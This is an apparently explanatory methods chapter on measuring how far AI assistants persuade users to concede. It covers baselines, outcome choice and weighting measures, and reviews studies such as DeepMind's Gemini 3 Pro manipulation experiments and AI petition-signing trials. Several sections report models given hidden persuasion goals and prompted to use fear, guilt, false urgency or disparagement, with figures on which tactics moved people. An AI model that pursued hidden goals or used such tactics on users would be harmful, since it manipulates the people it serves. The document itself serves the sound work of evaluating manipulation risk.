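Her *position* needs a scale fine enough to show partial movement, such as how much of the £10,000 she wants in each account. For opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used three questions, answered from 0 to 100, on whether people supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They reversed the scores for the second question and averaged all three.

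*Certainty* and *importance* need separate questions because they can differ. Participants in the same study rated their confidence at about 63 out of 100 on average, but the importance of the issue at about 43. Helen could be quite sure that savings accounts are safer and still not care much where this money goes.

How firmly a user holds an opinion also affects which kinds of persuasion work. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that tailoring a message to the person moves weak and moderate opinions but not strong ones. They chose an invented city so that nobody would start with an opinion. That suits a study of tailoring, but it removes the differences in prior commitment that a study of concessions needs.

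A *stated plan* records what Helen intends to do and by when. Her opinions are a poor substitute. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A second study, with eight persuasion strategies, found only a weak correlation (0.18) between attitude change and behaviour change, which could be due to chance. With so few conditions to compare, a moderate link could have gone undetected. Even so, an evaluator who records only Helen's opinion of shares can't assume that she will invest accordingly.

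A *price for switching* is the smallest payment for which Helen would give up her position. The evaluator asks whether she would put £1,000 into the fund for a year in return for £10, £25, £50 and so on, and records the lowest offer she accepts. To encourage honest answers, a computer picks one participant in twenty and one of the offers at random, and the bank carries out that person's answer to that offer. Because Helen's answers can't change which offer comes up, claiming to need £100 when she would accept £50 only risks missing a deal she would have liked. The people picked then leave the study, because their money has already moved.

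The amounts should be tested in advance. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their test with $2, nearly everyone took the cash, which would have left little to compare. Prices also depend on wealth, since £50 means more to a customer with little money. Anyone who later turns commitment into a weight should therefore use the price alongside the other answers, not in place of them.

### Faults of the baseline

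**Asking users for their position can commit them to it.** Once Helen has written that she will keep her money in savings, she may defend that answer because she gave it, and the evaluator would then see fewer concessions. The question could also make her wonder whether her savings earn enough, and so concede more. Frantzi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by asking about feminism only once, alongside questions on social media and climate change.

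Waiting between the question and the conversation may also help. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025), researchers showed people a randomly chosen number before asking for an estimate, such as the likelihood of a recession. The number influenced their answers, but the effect had faded by a follow-up survey. This is only indirect support for a delay, because the number came from someone else, while a user's stated plan is their own. A long delay also has a drawback, because Helen's bank could cut its interest rate in the meantime.

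Asking users about their starting position after the conversation doesn't solve the problem, because the conversation may have changed their answer. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) analyses the choice between asking before and asking after, and considers randomly assigning people to one or the other. It also considers a separate survey weeks or months earlier.

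To measure the effect of asking the baseline questions, the evaluator can skip them for a random half of the users who talk with the assistant and a random half of those who don't. Suppose that among users who were asked, 30% buy the fund with the assistant and 10% without it, while among users who weren't asked, 38% buy it with the assistant and 10% without it. The assistant's effect is then 20 points with the questions and 28 without them, so asking reduced it by 8 points. The evaluator can't count concessions for users without a baseline, but their purchases help show whether the count from the others is too low.

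**A first answer can be a bargaining stance.** Helen may tell her bank that she would never touch shares because she hopes for a better savings rate. If she then buys the fund, she appears to have abandoned a firm position that she never held. Real offers discourage such exaggeration because users could lose a deal they would have accepted. It also helps if someone other than the bank collects the answers and promises to keep them from the assistant. Yazan and colleagues did not tell their assistant what the participant had decided. Rahman and colleagues gave theirs the participant's ranking and reasons, which makes the assistant more responsive but would give a customer who knew about it a motive to overstate. The record should note whether the assistant was given the user's starting position.

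**A single reading is noisy.** People whose views stay the same all month may still answer 70 on Monday and 60 on Thursday. If the evaluator selects everyone who scored above 90 for certainty, some will have scored that high by chance, and their next score will tend to be lower even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Asking several questions on the same topic reduces this noise. The answers to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's three questions agreed closely, with a reliability score of 0.90 out of 1, but this shows agreement within one sitting, not whether people would answer the same way a week later.

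Taking a second baseline on another day shows how much people's answers drift before they meet the assistant. If the errors in the two readings are independent, averaging them reduces the typical error by about 30%, for example from 10 points to 7. But a second round of questions gives people another chance to become attached to their answers, which is another reason to include a group that isn't asked for a baseline.

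### A sample record

This invented record for Helen is completed before her conversation on 22 June. It uses the coin toss between the stock fund and the bond fund, and two baselines taken two weeks apart.

| Entry | First baseline, 1 June | Second baseline, 15 June |
|---|---|---|
| Position | £10,000 in savings, nothing in funds | The same |
| Certainty (0–100) | 85 | 75 |
| Importance (0–100) | 70 | 70 |
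| Stated plan | Leave the money alone until next summer | The same |
| Reason, in her words | "I may need it for the roof" | "I may need it for the roof" |
| Lowest price for putting £1,000 in the stock fund for a year | £50 | £50 |
| Relevant events | None | Bank cut its savings rate on 10 June |

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| System's goal | Helen moves money from savings into the stock fund by 22 July |
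| Source of the goal | Instruction in the assistant's prompt, version of 20 May |
| Date registered | 25 May, for both possible goals |
| How assigned | Coin toss on 16 June, without reference to her answers |
| Check on the prompt | Assistant promoted the assigned fund in 20 of 20 test conversations |
| Access to her answers | An outside researcher holds them; the assistant does not receive them |
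| Group | Answered baseline questions; will talk with the assistant |

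## Choosing which outcome counts as a concession

In Helen's record, the assistant's goal is to move her money into the stock fund by 22 July. The conversation could also have smaller effects, such as leading her to rate the fund a little higher, say that she now prefers it to savings, or start an application and abandon it. An evaluator has to decide in advance which of these outcomes count as concessions, because the same assistant can look powerful on one and harmless on another. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental attitudes, notes in its review of earlier research that the effects of conversational AI on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable.

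### Outcomes in order of cost

A useful way to order the outcomes is by what they cost the user.

| Outcome | Example | Cost to Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rating | She rates the fund 45 out of 100 instead of 30 | None |
| Flip | She now says the fund is a better place for her money than savings | Perhaps some embarrassment |
| Hypothetical decision | She puts most of an imaginary £10,000 in the fund | Some thought |
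| Signature | She signs a form registering her interest in the fund | Her name, and probably some marketing emails |
| Effort | She spends half an hour on the fund's application | Her time |
| Money | She moves £2,000 into the fund | £2,000 at risk |

A *changed rating* shows that Helen gave a different answer. She may think better of the fund, or she may be guessing what the bank wants to hear. But ratings pick up small changes, such as when a saver is still opposed but less strongly.

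A *flip* shows that Helen now takes the other side, which matters if she is about to vote or choose. But it only records what she says, and the dividing line between the sides is somewhat arbitrary. A *hypothetical decision* adds a trade-off, since every imaginary pound she puts in the fund must come out of savings. However, she may take much more risk with imaginary money than with the money for her roof.

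Other people may see a customer's *signature*, and it has consequences after the conversation ends. But people also sign things to be agreeable, or to get the person asking to go away. *Effort* is harder to explain by politeness, because a customer who only wants to please the assistant will probably stop after a few minutes. But effort also depends on free time, so a retired customer may do more than a busy one who is equally convinced.

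Giving money is usually the best evidence that the assistant changed what someone is prepared to do. This can be measured in conversations with AI, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI obtained larger real-money donations than professional canvassers did. The amount matters, though, and participants may give more freely from a bonus they received five minutes earlier than from their own savings.

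The order of difficulty can change from case to case. Signing a petition against an employer may be much harder for a user than donating £1, and a purchase with a 30-day refund is easier to make than one without. The evaluator should therefore ask a few users in a pilot which actions they would find hardest.

A user's actions alone don't show whether the assistant changed their opinion. Helen might move the £2,000 because the assistant convinced her, or because she was tired of arguing. She might also come to believe that the fund is better but not move the money because she needs the cash for her roof. So it helps to record at least one opinion and one consequential action for every user.

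### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured both across nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The AI model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a real proposal, such as ending tax breaks for British private schools. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in health they said which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements.

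The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three roughly equal groups. The control group read cards that favoured one side. The other two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For one of these groups, the researchers prompted the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. For the other, they gave the model the goal but instructed it not to deceive people or make things up. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again.

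Akbulut and colleagues split the results by participants' starting positions. Participants who initially disagreed with the position promoted by the model or the cards had a *flipped belief* if they crossed the midpoint to the promoted side. Those who were neutral or already agreed could only have a *strengthened belief*, which meant moving at least halfway from their first answer to the extreme. Someone who supported a policy at 60, for example, would have to reach 80. Only the flips are clearly concessions. Someone who moves from 60 to 90 has become more convinced of a view she already held, and someone who moves from 50 to 90 has formed a view without giving one up.

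Participants then had two chances to act. In the policy experiments, they could anonymously sign a petition and donate some of a £3, $3 or ₹180 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a professional adviser about their plan, and could keep a second small bonus or invest it in the plan. They were told the investment might double, hold its value or halve. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a three- to seven-day trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and the investment were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

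The paper reports *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 327 of the participants whom the manipulative model opposed flipped and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Among those who read opposing cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The share who flipped was 65% in the first group and 35% in the second, so people in the first group were less than twice as likely to flip, not 3.44 times as likely.

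The table gives percentages calculated from the counts in the paper's appendices, with the published odds ratios in brackets. A dagger marks a difference from the cards that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Flipped belief | 31% | 46% (1.83†) | 49% (2.10†) |
| Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% (1.39†) | 56% (1.46†) |
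| Signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25†) | 40% (1.34†) |
| Donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Flipped belief | 35% | 62% (3.05†) | 65% (3.44†) |
| Strengthened belief | 17% | 42% (3.53†) | 49% (4.76†) |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38†) | 62% (1.52†) |
| **Health** | | | |
| Flipped belief | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42†) |
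| Strengthened belief | 58% | 50% (0.73†) | 59% (1.04) |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Bought supplement trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The cards also argued for one side, so these figures can't be used as Dahl's M for the AI's total effect. In the policy experiments, 31% of the people who read opposing cards flipped. Some of them would probably have changed their answer anyway, and the cards presumably persuaded others. If so, the AI's advantage over the cards understates its total effect.

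The choice of comparison also affects which subject looks safest. When told to manipulate, the AI flipped 55% of its opponents in health and 49% in public policy. The researchers still conclude that it was least effective in health, because the cards they compared it with worked so well there. They presented these cards as reviews from focus groups, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards. The rule for a flip was also slightly easier to meet in health, where ending at exactly 50 was enough. The model may have been less persuasive too, since participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health. It is hard to tell from these data how much each factor contributed.

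Finance has the highest share of flips, but people had little reason to be attached to one of two funds they had just heard of. They were also deciding what to do with an imaginary sum, whereas the policy question asked for their opinion on a real dispute. The large effect in finance may therefore reflect weaker starting positions as much as a more persuasive model. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, that the company is still exploring how to ethically test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and cautions that behaviour in the experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

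The money tasks also differ in cost. A donor gives the money away, a buyer gets a supplement for it, and an investor might double it. About half of the people who read cards invested their bonus, while only about one in ten donated or bought the trial. Requests for an adviser are even harder to interpret. A participant might want help carrying out the plan, or a second opinion because she doesn't trust what the AI told her.

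Measuring costly actions takes larger samples because fewer people take them and the effects tend to be smaller. In the policy experiments, donations rose by 2.6 percentage points (before rounding) when the model was told to manipulate. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size requires about 2,700 people in each group, but the experiments had about 1,200. Detecting the non-manipulative model's effect on flips would take only about 180 initially opposed people in each group. The missing dagger beside the donations is therefore weak evidence that the AI had no effect on them.

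The choice of outcome can reverse a comparison between countries. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were less likely than those in Britain and America to strengthen their beliefs, but more likely to act.

Google DeepMind also uses these measurements when deciding whether to release a model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model was more effective than the non-AI baseline but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and did not reach the company's alert threshold for harmful manipulation. The comparison with earlier models shows whether the risk is growing but gives little information about how large it already was.

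### Actions that follow the user's final belief

In the policy experiments, each participant saw the petition that matched their final view. If the model argued for high-speed rail and a participant still opposed it at the end, she would see a petition against it. Signing that petition would go against the model's goal.

Akbulut and colleagues define the outcome as signing a petition aligned with the model's goal, so a signature on a petition opposing that goal should count as a failure for the model. They do not state this rule explicitly, but their definition implies it, and their totals include people on both sides.

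In an invented example, 1,000 people talk with the AI and 1,000 read cards. Afterwards, 600 people in the AI group and 500 in the card group agree with the goal. Half the people on each side sign the petition they are offered.

| | AI | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures for the goal | 300 | 250 |
| Signatures against the goal | 200 | 250 |
| All signatures | 500 | 500 |

The AI has an advantage of 50 signatures if we count only those for the goal, and no advantage if we count them all. It changed what people believed, and therefore which petition they saw, but it didn't make anyone more willing to sign. The 50 extra signatures are real, but they follow from the change in belief, so they aren't separate evidence of an effect on action.

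The scoring is less clear in finance, where the outcome is investing the bonus in the plan the participant has just settled on. The definition doesn't mention the model's goal, so someone who rejected the model's advice to buy the risky fund, put everything in the stable one and then invested her bonus would apparently count as a success. If so, the rise from 52% to 62% includes an unknown number of people who acted against the goal. A conversation about investing might make people more confident in whatever plan they chose.

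To avoid this problem, an evaluator can choose the action in advance and offer it to everyone. Helen's bank would count all purchases of the stock fund, including those by customers who say at the end that they still prefer savings. If any of these customers buy the fund, the bank would want to know why.

### Manipulative cues and success

Instead of measuring these outcomes, a bank could count manipulative tactics in the assistant's messages, which requires no customer survey or control group. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such a count predicts success. They used a language model to look for eight tactics, or *cues*, in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency.

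When the prompt told the model to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% when the prompt gave it only the goal. But 49% of opponents conceded to the model under the first prompt and 46% under the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cues did not always correlate with persuasion in the expected direction. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when the model disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the differences. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, in which case guilt would look ineffective even if it helped. The researchers also did not correct for testing many cues at once.

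The automatic count can also be unreliable. The language model agreed with experts on 94.8% of the clear examples but with ordinary raters on only 57.3% of a harder set, so two evaluators could get quite different cue counts from the same transcripts on harder cases.

In the health experiments, the instruction to manipulate did increase flips, from 41% to 55%. The researchers didn't count cues there, so it's unclear whether the tactics themselves caused the increase.

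### Signatures on real petitions

The best evidence on actions that require effort or sacrifice comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in April 2026. Its two experiments involved 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part in both. Unlike the DeepMind study, they used real petitions and fixed each petition's direction in advance, so everyone assigned to a petition was offered the same one to sign.

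Each participant got one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the welfare of pigs. About four-fifths talked with an AI model that was trying to get them to sign and had instructions not to reveal this. The rest talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. The average conversation lasted seven minutes.

Signing required much more of participants than ticking a box that says "I would sign". They had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

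In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models and different persuasion strategies, the increase was 19.7 points. Because the control group heard nothing about the petition, 0.128 and 0.197 are estimates of Dahl's M for the whole conversation.

The first experiment also included outcomes with other costs:

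- Participants could donate some of a bonus worth between 50p and £4. The AI raised the average share they gave by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8p.
- They could click a button up to 100 times, with each click earning 3p for the campaign group. Those who had talked about the petition made 2.3 more clicks on average, but this effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.
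- They could redirect the money raised for the group to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The AI raised the share who left it with the group by 11.3 points.

The effects were largest where people gave up least. Leaving the money with the campaign group cost participants nothing and signing took a minute or two, while donating took their own money and clicking took patience. The units differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an evaluator shouldn't use the effect on signatures to predict how many people would hand over their savings.

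Participants also rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation. The researchers detected no correlation between effects on support and effects on signing across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment (0.05) or the eight strategies in the second (0.18).

These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they do not show whether participants who changed their minds were more likely to sign than those who didn't. With only 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is also compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

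The content of the conversations gives more convincing evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, versions of the AI that people said taught them more had much larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87) but not on signing (−0.15). In the second, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to sign and 23.7 for letting the model combine all the strategies.

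An evaluator who measured only attitudes might therefore have named the factual strategy the most influential of the eight, even though it was the least effective at getting signatures. The mistake would have been modest here, because all eight strategies worked fairly well.

These results have limited generality because participants were paid to talk with the AI, and most people would not spend seven minutes with a chatbot trying to get their signature. The actions also required fairly little of participants, as the researchers acknowledge.

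### Conversion and mobilisation

In an exploratory analysis, attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on actions came mostly from people who had. A further check suggested that this pattern wasn't simply due to supporters having less room to raise their ratings.

Political scientists distinguish between changing people's minds (*conversion*) and getting people who already agree to act (*mobilisation*). Suppose Tom has always thought the voting system is unfair but has never acted on it, and a chatbot persuades him to sign a petition for electoral reform. The chatbot has influenced what he did, and M captures that if he wouldn't otherwise have signed. But he hasn't given up any opinion, so his signature doesn't show whether the chatbot could win over someone who likes the present system.

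A table for Helen's bank would keep the two kinds of influence apart:

| | Only the stated opinion changes | The customer takes a costly action |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting position conflicts with the goal** | *Concession in opinion:* Helen planned to stay in savings and now says the fund is better, but leaves her money where it is | *Concession in action:* Helen planned to stay in savings and moves £2,000 into the fund |
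| **Starting position agrees with the goal** | *Strengthening:* a customer who already preferred the fund becomes more certain of it | *Mobilisation:* a customer who had meant to buy the fund for months finally does so |

Only the top row contains concessions. The right-hand column contains the costly actions, so a bank that counted everything in that column as a concession would wrongly include every customer in the bottom cell.

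Suppose 500 customers plan to stay in savings and another 500 already favour the fund. With the assistant, 20 of the first group and 180 of the second buy the fund. In a control group of the same size and make-up, the numbers are 10 and 90. The assistant has raised purchases from 100 to 200, so M is 0.10 overall, but it is only 0.02 among those who planned to stay in savings, compared with 0.18 among those who already favoured the fund. The assistant is much better at getting willing customers to buy than at changing settled plans. An evaluator who reported all 200 purchases as concessions would hide this difference.

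Each row therefore needs its own control group, or at least its own line in the results. The DeepMind study separated flips from strengthening for beliefs, but its counts of signatures and donations combine people who began on either side. The political action experiments separated supporters from others, but the first experiment counted people as supporters only if they scored above 5 on a seven-point scale. The other group therefore included people who were already mildly in favour, and some of its attitude change was probably strengthening.

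Classifying people by opinion alone may also put someone in the wrong row. Tom might support electoral reform but have decided never to give his email address to a campaign. If the chatbot talks him into signing, he has given up a plan, and his signature is a concession even though his opinion of the voting system hasn't changed. To classify him correctly, the evaluator must ask him both what he thinks of the cause and whether he would sign before the conversation starts.

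## Weighting a concession by prior commitment

Customers who opposed the fund at the start can concede very different amounts. Suppose Helen's bank asks each customer, before and after the conversation, how likely the fund is to beat a savings account over five years. One customer goes from 49% to 51%. He counts as a flip because he crossed the midpoint, although his answer might have changed by two points if the bank had asked him twice without the conversation in between. Another goes from 5% to 45%. She has dropped most of her objection but doesn't count as a flip, because she still expects the savings account to do better.

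Counting the points that people move avoids this fault. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 argue against the view that each participant had just given on a scale from 0 to 100, and scored how many points the participant moved towards the model's side. Under this rule, a move from 50 to 60 counts the same as one from 5 to 15. Whether the two should count equally depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and the alternatives below suit different questions.

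### The share of opponents who switch

The *switch fraction* keeps the flip but counts it only among people who could have flipped:

switch fraction = opponents who end on the system's side / all initial opponents

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,994 people that used the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which a participant switched to the model's prediction. Participants predicted whether a speed dater would want to see a date again, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. The researchers also calculated the *agreement fraction*, the share of all final predictions that matched the model's. Suppose someone agrees with the model on 14 of 20 dates from the start and switches on three of the other six. Her agreement fraction is 85% and her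 switch fraction is 50%. If she had never switched, her agreement fraction would still have been 70%.

The switch fraction was also more sensitive to the model's stated accuracy. The researchers gave different groups different accuracy figures but showed everyone the same predictions. Before participants received any feedback, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching and under 4% of the variation in agreement. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) also treats switching as the stricter measure of trust. The models in these older experiments gave one-line predictions and didn't argue, so the results don't show how persuasive current assistants are. The definition still works for customers who oppose a fund.

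The switch fraction is appropriate when only a person's final side matters, as in a vote or a yes-or-no purchase. It ignores a customer whose likelihood of buying rises from 5% to 45%. It also leaves less data, because it uses only the cases where the person initially disagreed with the model. *Why not both?* (2023) reports switching rates between 34% and 50% for four ways of presenting a model's prediction, but with this smaller set of cases, the tests could not detect a difference among the four.

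A single switch fraction also combines people the system corrected with people it misled. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) separates the two. Among participants with experience of AI who received text explanations, the switch rate was 51.1% when the participant had been wrong and the AI was right, and 36.9% when the participant had been right and the AI was wrong. This separation requires a correct answer, which many opinions and investment choices don't have.

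### How much of the gap the user closed

*Weight of advice* gives credit for partial movement. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) attributes the formula to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the assistant recommends putting all £10,000 in the fund and Helen moves £2,000, her weight of advice is 0.2. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she followed it exactly. The formula requires an initial answer, so in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices before and after they saw a model's prediction.

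The formula works badly when the initial answer is close to the advice. If a customer already planned to put £10,000 in the fund, the formula divides by zero. If he planned £9,900 and ends with £9,700, his weight of advice is −200/100, or −2. The average for him and Helen is then −0.9, which suggests that the assistant moves people away from its advice, even though the two of them together put £1,800 more in the fund than they had planned.

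Researchers usually exclude cases with very small gaps, limit the ratio to between 0 and 1, or both. With the limit, the average for Helen and this customer becomes 0.1. But it also turns every negative value into zero, which hides customers who moved away from the fund because the assistant annoyed them. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed values from −5 to 5, which kept the cases where people's confidence rose above the level given in the advice.

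The method of averaging also matters. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played city managers. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, received a number as advice and then forecast again. The researchers had written the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

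| Labelled source of the advice | Average of individual ratios | One weight fitted to all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The human expert ranks first in one column, and the city's AI system ranks first in the other. Both columns use nearly the same rounds, but the fitted weight counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between the initial forecast and the advice. A player who began 200 units from the advice therefore counts 16 times as much as one who began 50 units away. The differences between sources could all be due to chance, and the players met the sources in a fixed order on different tasks, so the table is not evidence of whether people prefer AI advice. But because the ranking changes with the method of averaging, an evaluator should choose the method before seeing the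 results.

An average may also fail to describe any actual user. In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, participants changed their answers in only 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task. Those who did change them used advice in much the same way whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from people. Moore and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5. They divided 84 participants into two groups, one of which moved about 4 points on average and the other about 44. The overall average is about 23 points, far from either group's average. Their method was bound to produce two groups, and they note that the amount of movement largely determined the split. Even so, an evaluator should report how many users moved as well as how far they moved.

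Finally, the formula needs a number for the advice. If an assistant praises the fund without naming an amount, the evaluator has to supply one, and the system's goal is the natural choice.

### Log-odds shift

If the user's answer is a probability, a third option is the *log-odds shift*. The odds of a claim are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the user gives it. The shift is the change in their natural logarithm:

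log-odds shift = ln[final p / (1 − final p)] − ln[initial p / (1 − initial p)]

We use odds because of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability. Under this rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true to how likely it would be if the claim were false. Two people who judge the evidence alike should therefore multiply their odds by the same factor, wherever they started. Taking the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so the same evidence should shift both people's log odds by the same amount.

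That assumption fails when the scale doesn't measure probability. Someone who rates her support for a policy at 5 out of 100 isn't assigning a 5% probability to anything, so odds calculated from her rating have no meaning.

The measure is also highly sensitive near the ends of the scale. A move from 1% to 2% is a shift of 0.70, while a move from 50% to 60% is a shift of only 0.41, although few people choose carefully between 1% and 2%. A user who starts at 0% and moves at all has an infinite shift. Evaluators usually replace 0% with a small number, but the shift then depends on which number they choose. For a user who ends at 10%, the shift is 2.40 if the evaluator substitutes 1% and 4.71 if she substitutes 0.1%.

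### Two users who moved ten points

Suppose the bank's assistant argues that the fund is certain to beat savings, a probability of 100%. Ruth's estimate of that probability rises from 50% to 60%, and Owen's from 5% to 15%. The table also includes the two customers from the beginning.

| Customer | Before | After | Flip | Weight of advice | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% | 60% | No | 0.20 | 0.41 |
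| Owen | 5% | 15% | No | 0.105 | 1.21 |
| Just crossed the midpoint | 49% | 51% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Dropped most of her objection | 5% | 45% | No | 0.42 | 2.74 |

Ruth and Owen each moved ten points toward the assistant's position, Ruth from 50% to 60% and Owen from 5% to 15%. Ruth scores higher on weight of advice because she closed 10 of the 50 points between her and the assistant, while Owen closed 10 of 95. Owen scores higher on the log-odds shift because his odds rose from 1:19 to about 1:6, a factor of 3.35, while Ruth's rose by a factor of 1.5. The evidence that would justify Owen's move would have taken Ruth from 50% to 77%.

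Weight of advice measures how much of the distance to the system's goal the user covered. It suits a bank that wants to know how closely customers follow a recommended amount. The log-odds shift measures how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the user's change in belief. It suits a researcher comparing the force of different arguments across people who started in different places. The switch fraction measures the share of opponents who ended on the system's side. The switch fraction is useful if customers buy the fund only when they think it will probably beat savings. In that case, Owen won't buy it despite his large shift in log-odds.

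Ruth began undecided, so her move isn't clearly a concession, whatever she scores. Weight of advice also depends on the percentage the assistant argues for. If the assistant had argued for 60%, Ruth would have scored 1.0 and Owen 0.18.

The choice of measure can also change whether one version of an assistant appears more persuasive than the others in a real experiment. In the flood-barrier study by Yazan and colleagues, the version that was neutral in tone and didn't tailor its explanations weakened people's confidence in the experts the most. But the four versions did not differ detectably in how many people changed their decision about the budget.

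### The cost of refusing and the cost of conceding

All of these measures, like Dahl's M, describe the change in the user. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a measure of power must also include what A gives up to acquire and use it and what B would lose by not complying. He called what B would lose the *strength* of A's power. Suppose two managers can each get an employee to work on a Saturday whenever they ask. If the employee refuses, one manager can only sulk, while the other can dismiss him. M is the same for both managers, but the second has stronger power because the employee would lose more by refusing.

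In the literal sense, a user loses almost nothing by refusing a system that only talks. Helen loses nothing by telling the assistant no, but she would lose a better savings rate if the bank offered it only to customers who bought the fund.

For measuring persuasion, what the user gives up by conceding is more useful than what they would lose by refusing. Someone who weighs the two concedes only when refusing looks worse, so if Helen gives up something worth £50 to her, whatever moved her must have outweighed £50. Before her conversation, she refused £25 to put £1,000 in the fund for a year but accepted £50. If she later does it for no payment, and nothing else has changed her mind, the assistant has achieved what would otherwise have taken a payment of more than £25 and at most £50.

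An evaluator can therefore weight each concession by the user's price for switching:

cost-weighted share = total price of opponents who conceded / total price of all opponents

Suppose nine customers would each switch for £10 and a tenth for £500. An assistant that persuades only the nine scores 15% (£90 out of £590), while one that persuades only the tenth scores 85%. But the tenth customer may just be rich rather than more committed. The formula also can't assign a weight to the most committed people, who would refuse any offer. Sorting customers into a few bands by price, certainty and importance avoids both problems, although it loses some detail.

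Harsanyi's other cost, the cost to A, is also worth recording, because a count of concessions makes an assistant that needs forty messages to obtain a concession look as powerful as one that needs three.

### Distance from the goal as a measure of commitment

Customers who start furthest from the assistant's goal may be less committed to their position than those who start closer, so giving their concessions the most weight can mislead an evaluator who never asked about price, certainty or importance. For example, one customer has worked out with her accountant that she wants exactly £5,000 in the fund, and another has everything in savings because he never thought about it. She is closer to the assistant's goal of £10,000 but will probably be harder to move.

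Even a probability doesn't fully show how firmly someone holds it. A customer who has studied the fund for a week and one who has never heard of it may both say there is a 50% chance it will beat savings. A single news story might move the newcomer to 70% and leave the other at 50%.

Liu and Sinchaisri use a model of advice-taking that makes the same point mathematically. A person has an initial estimate with uncertainty σ₀ and believes that the advice has a typical error of σₐ. If both follow a normal distribution and the person updates by Bayes' rule, then

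weight of advice = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₐ²)

The weight of advice in this formula depends on how uncertain the user is about each estimate, not on how far apart the estimates are. Suppose two customers both expect the fund to return 2% a year, and the assistant forecasts 8%. Both think the forecast could easily be off by 2 percentage points (σₐ = 2). One is equally unsure of her own estimate (σ₀ = 2), so her weight of advice is 4/8, or 0.5, and she moves to 5%. The other is surer of his (σ₀ = 1), so his weight is 1/5, or 0.2, and he moves to 3.2%.

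A low weight of advice can therefore result from a committed user as well as an unpersuasive system. If one bank's customers are more certain of their views than another's, the same assistant will score lower at the first bank.

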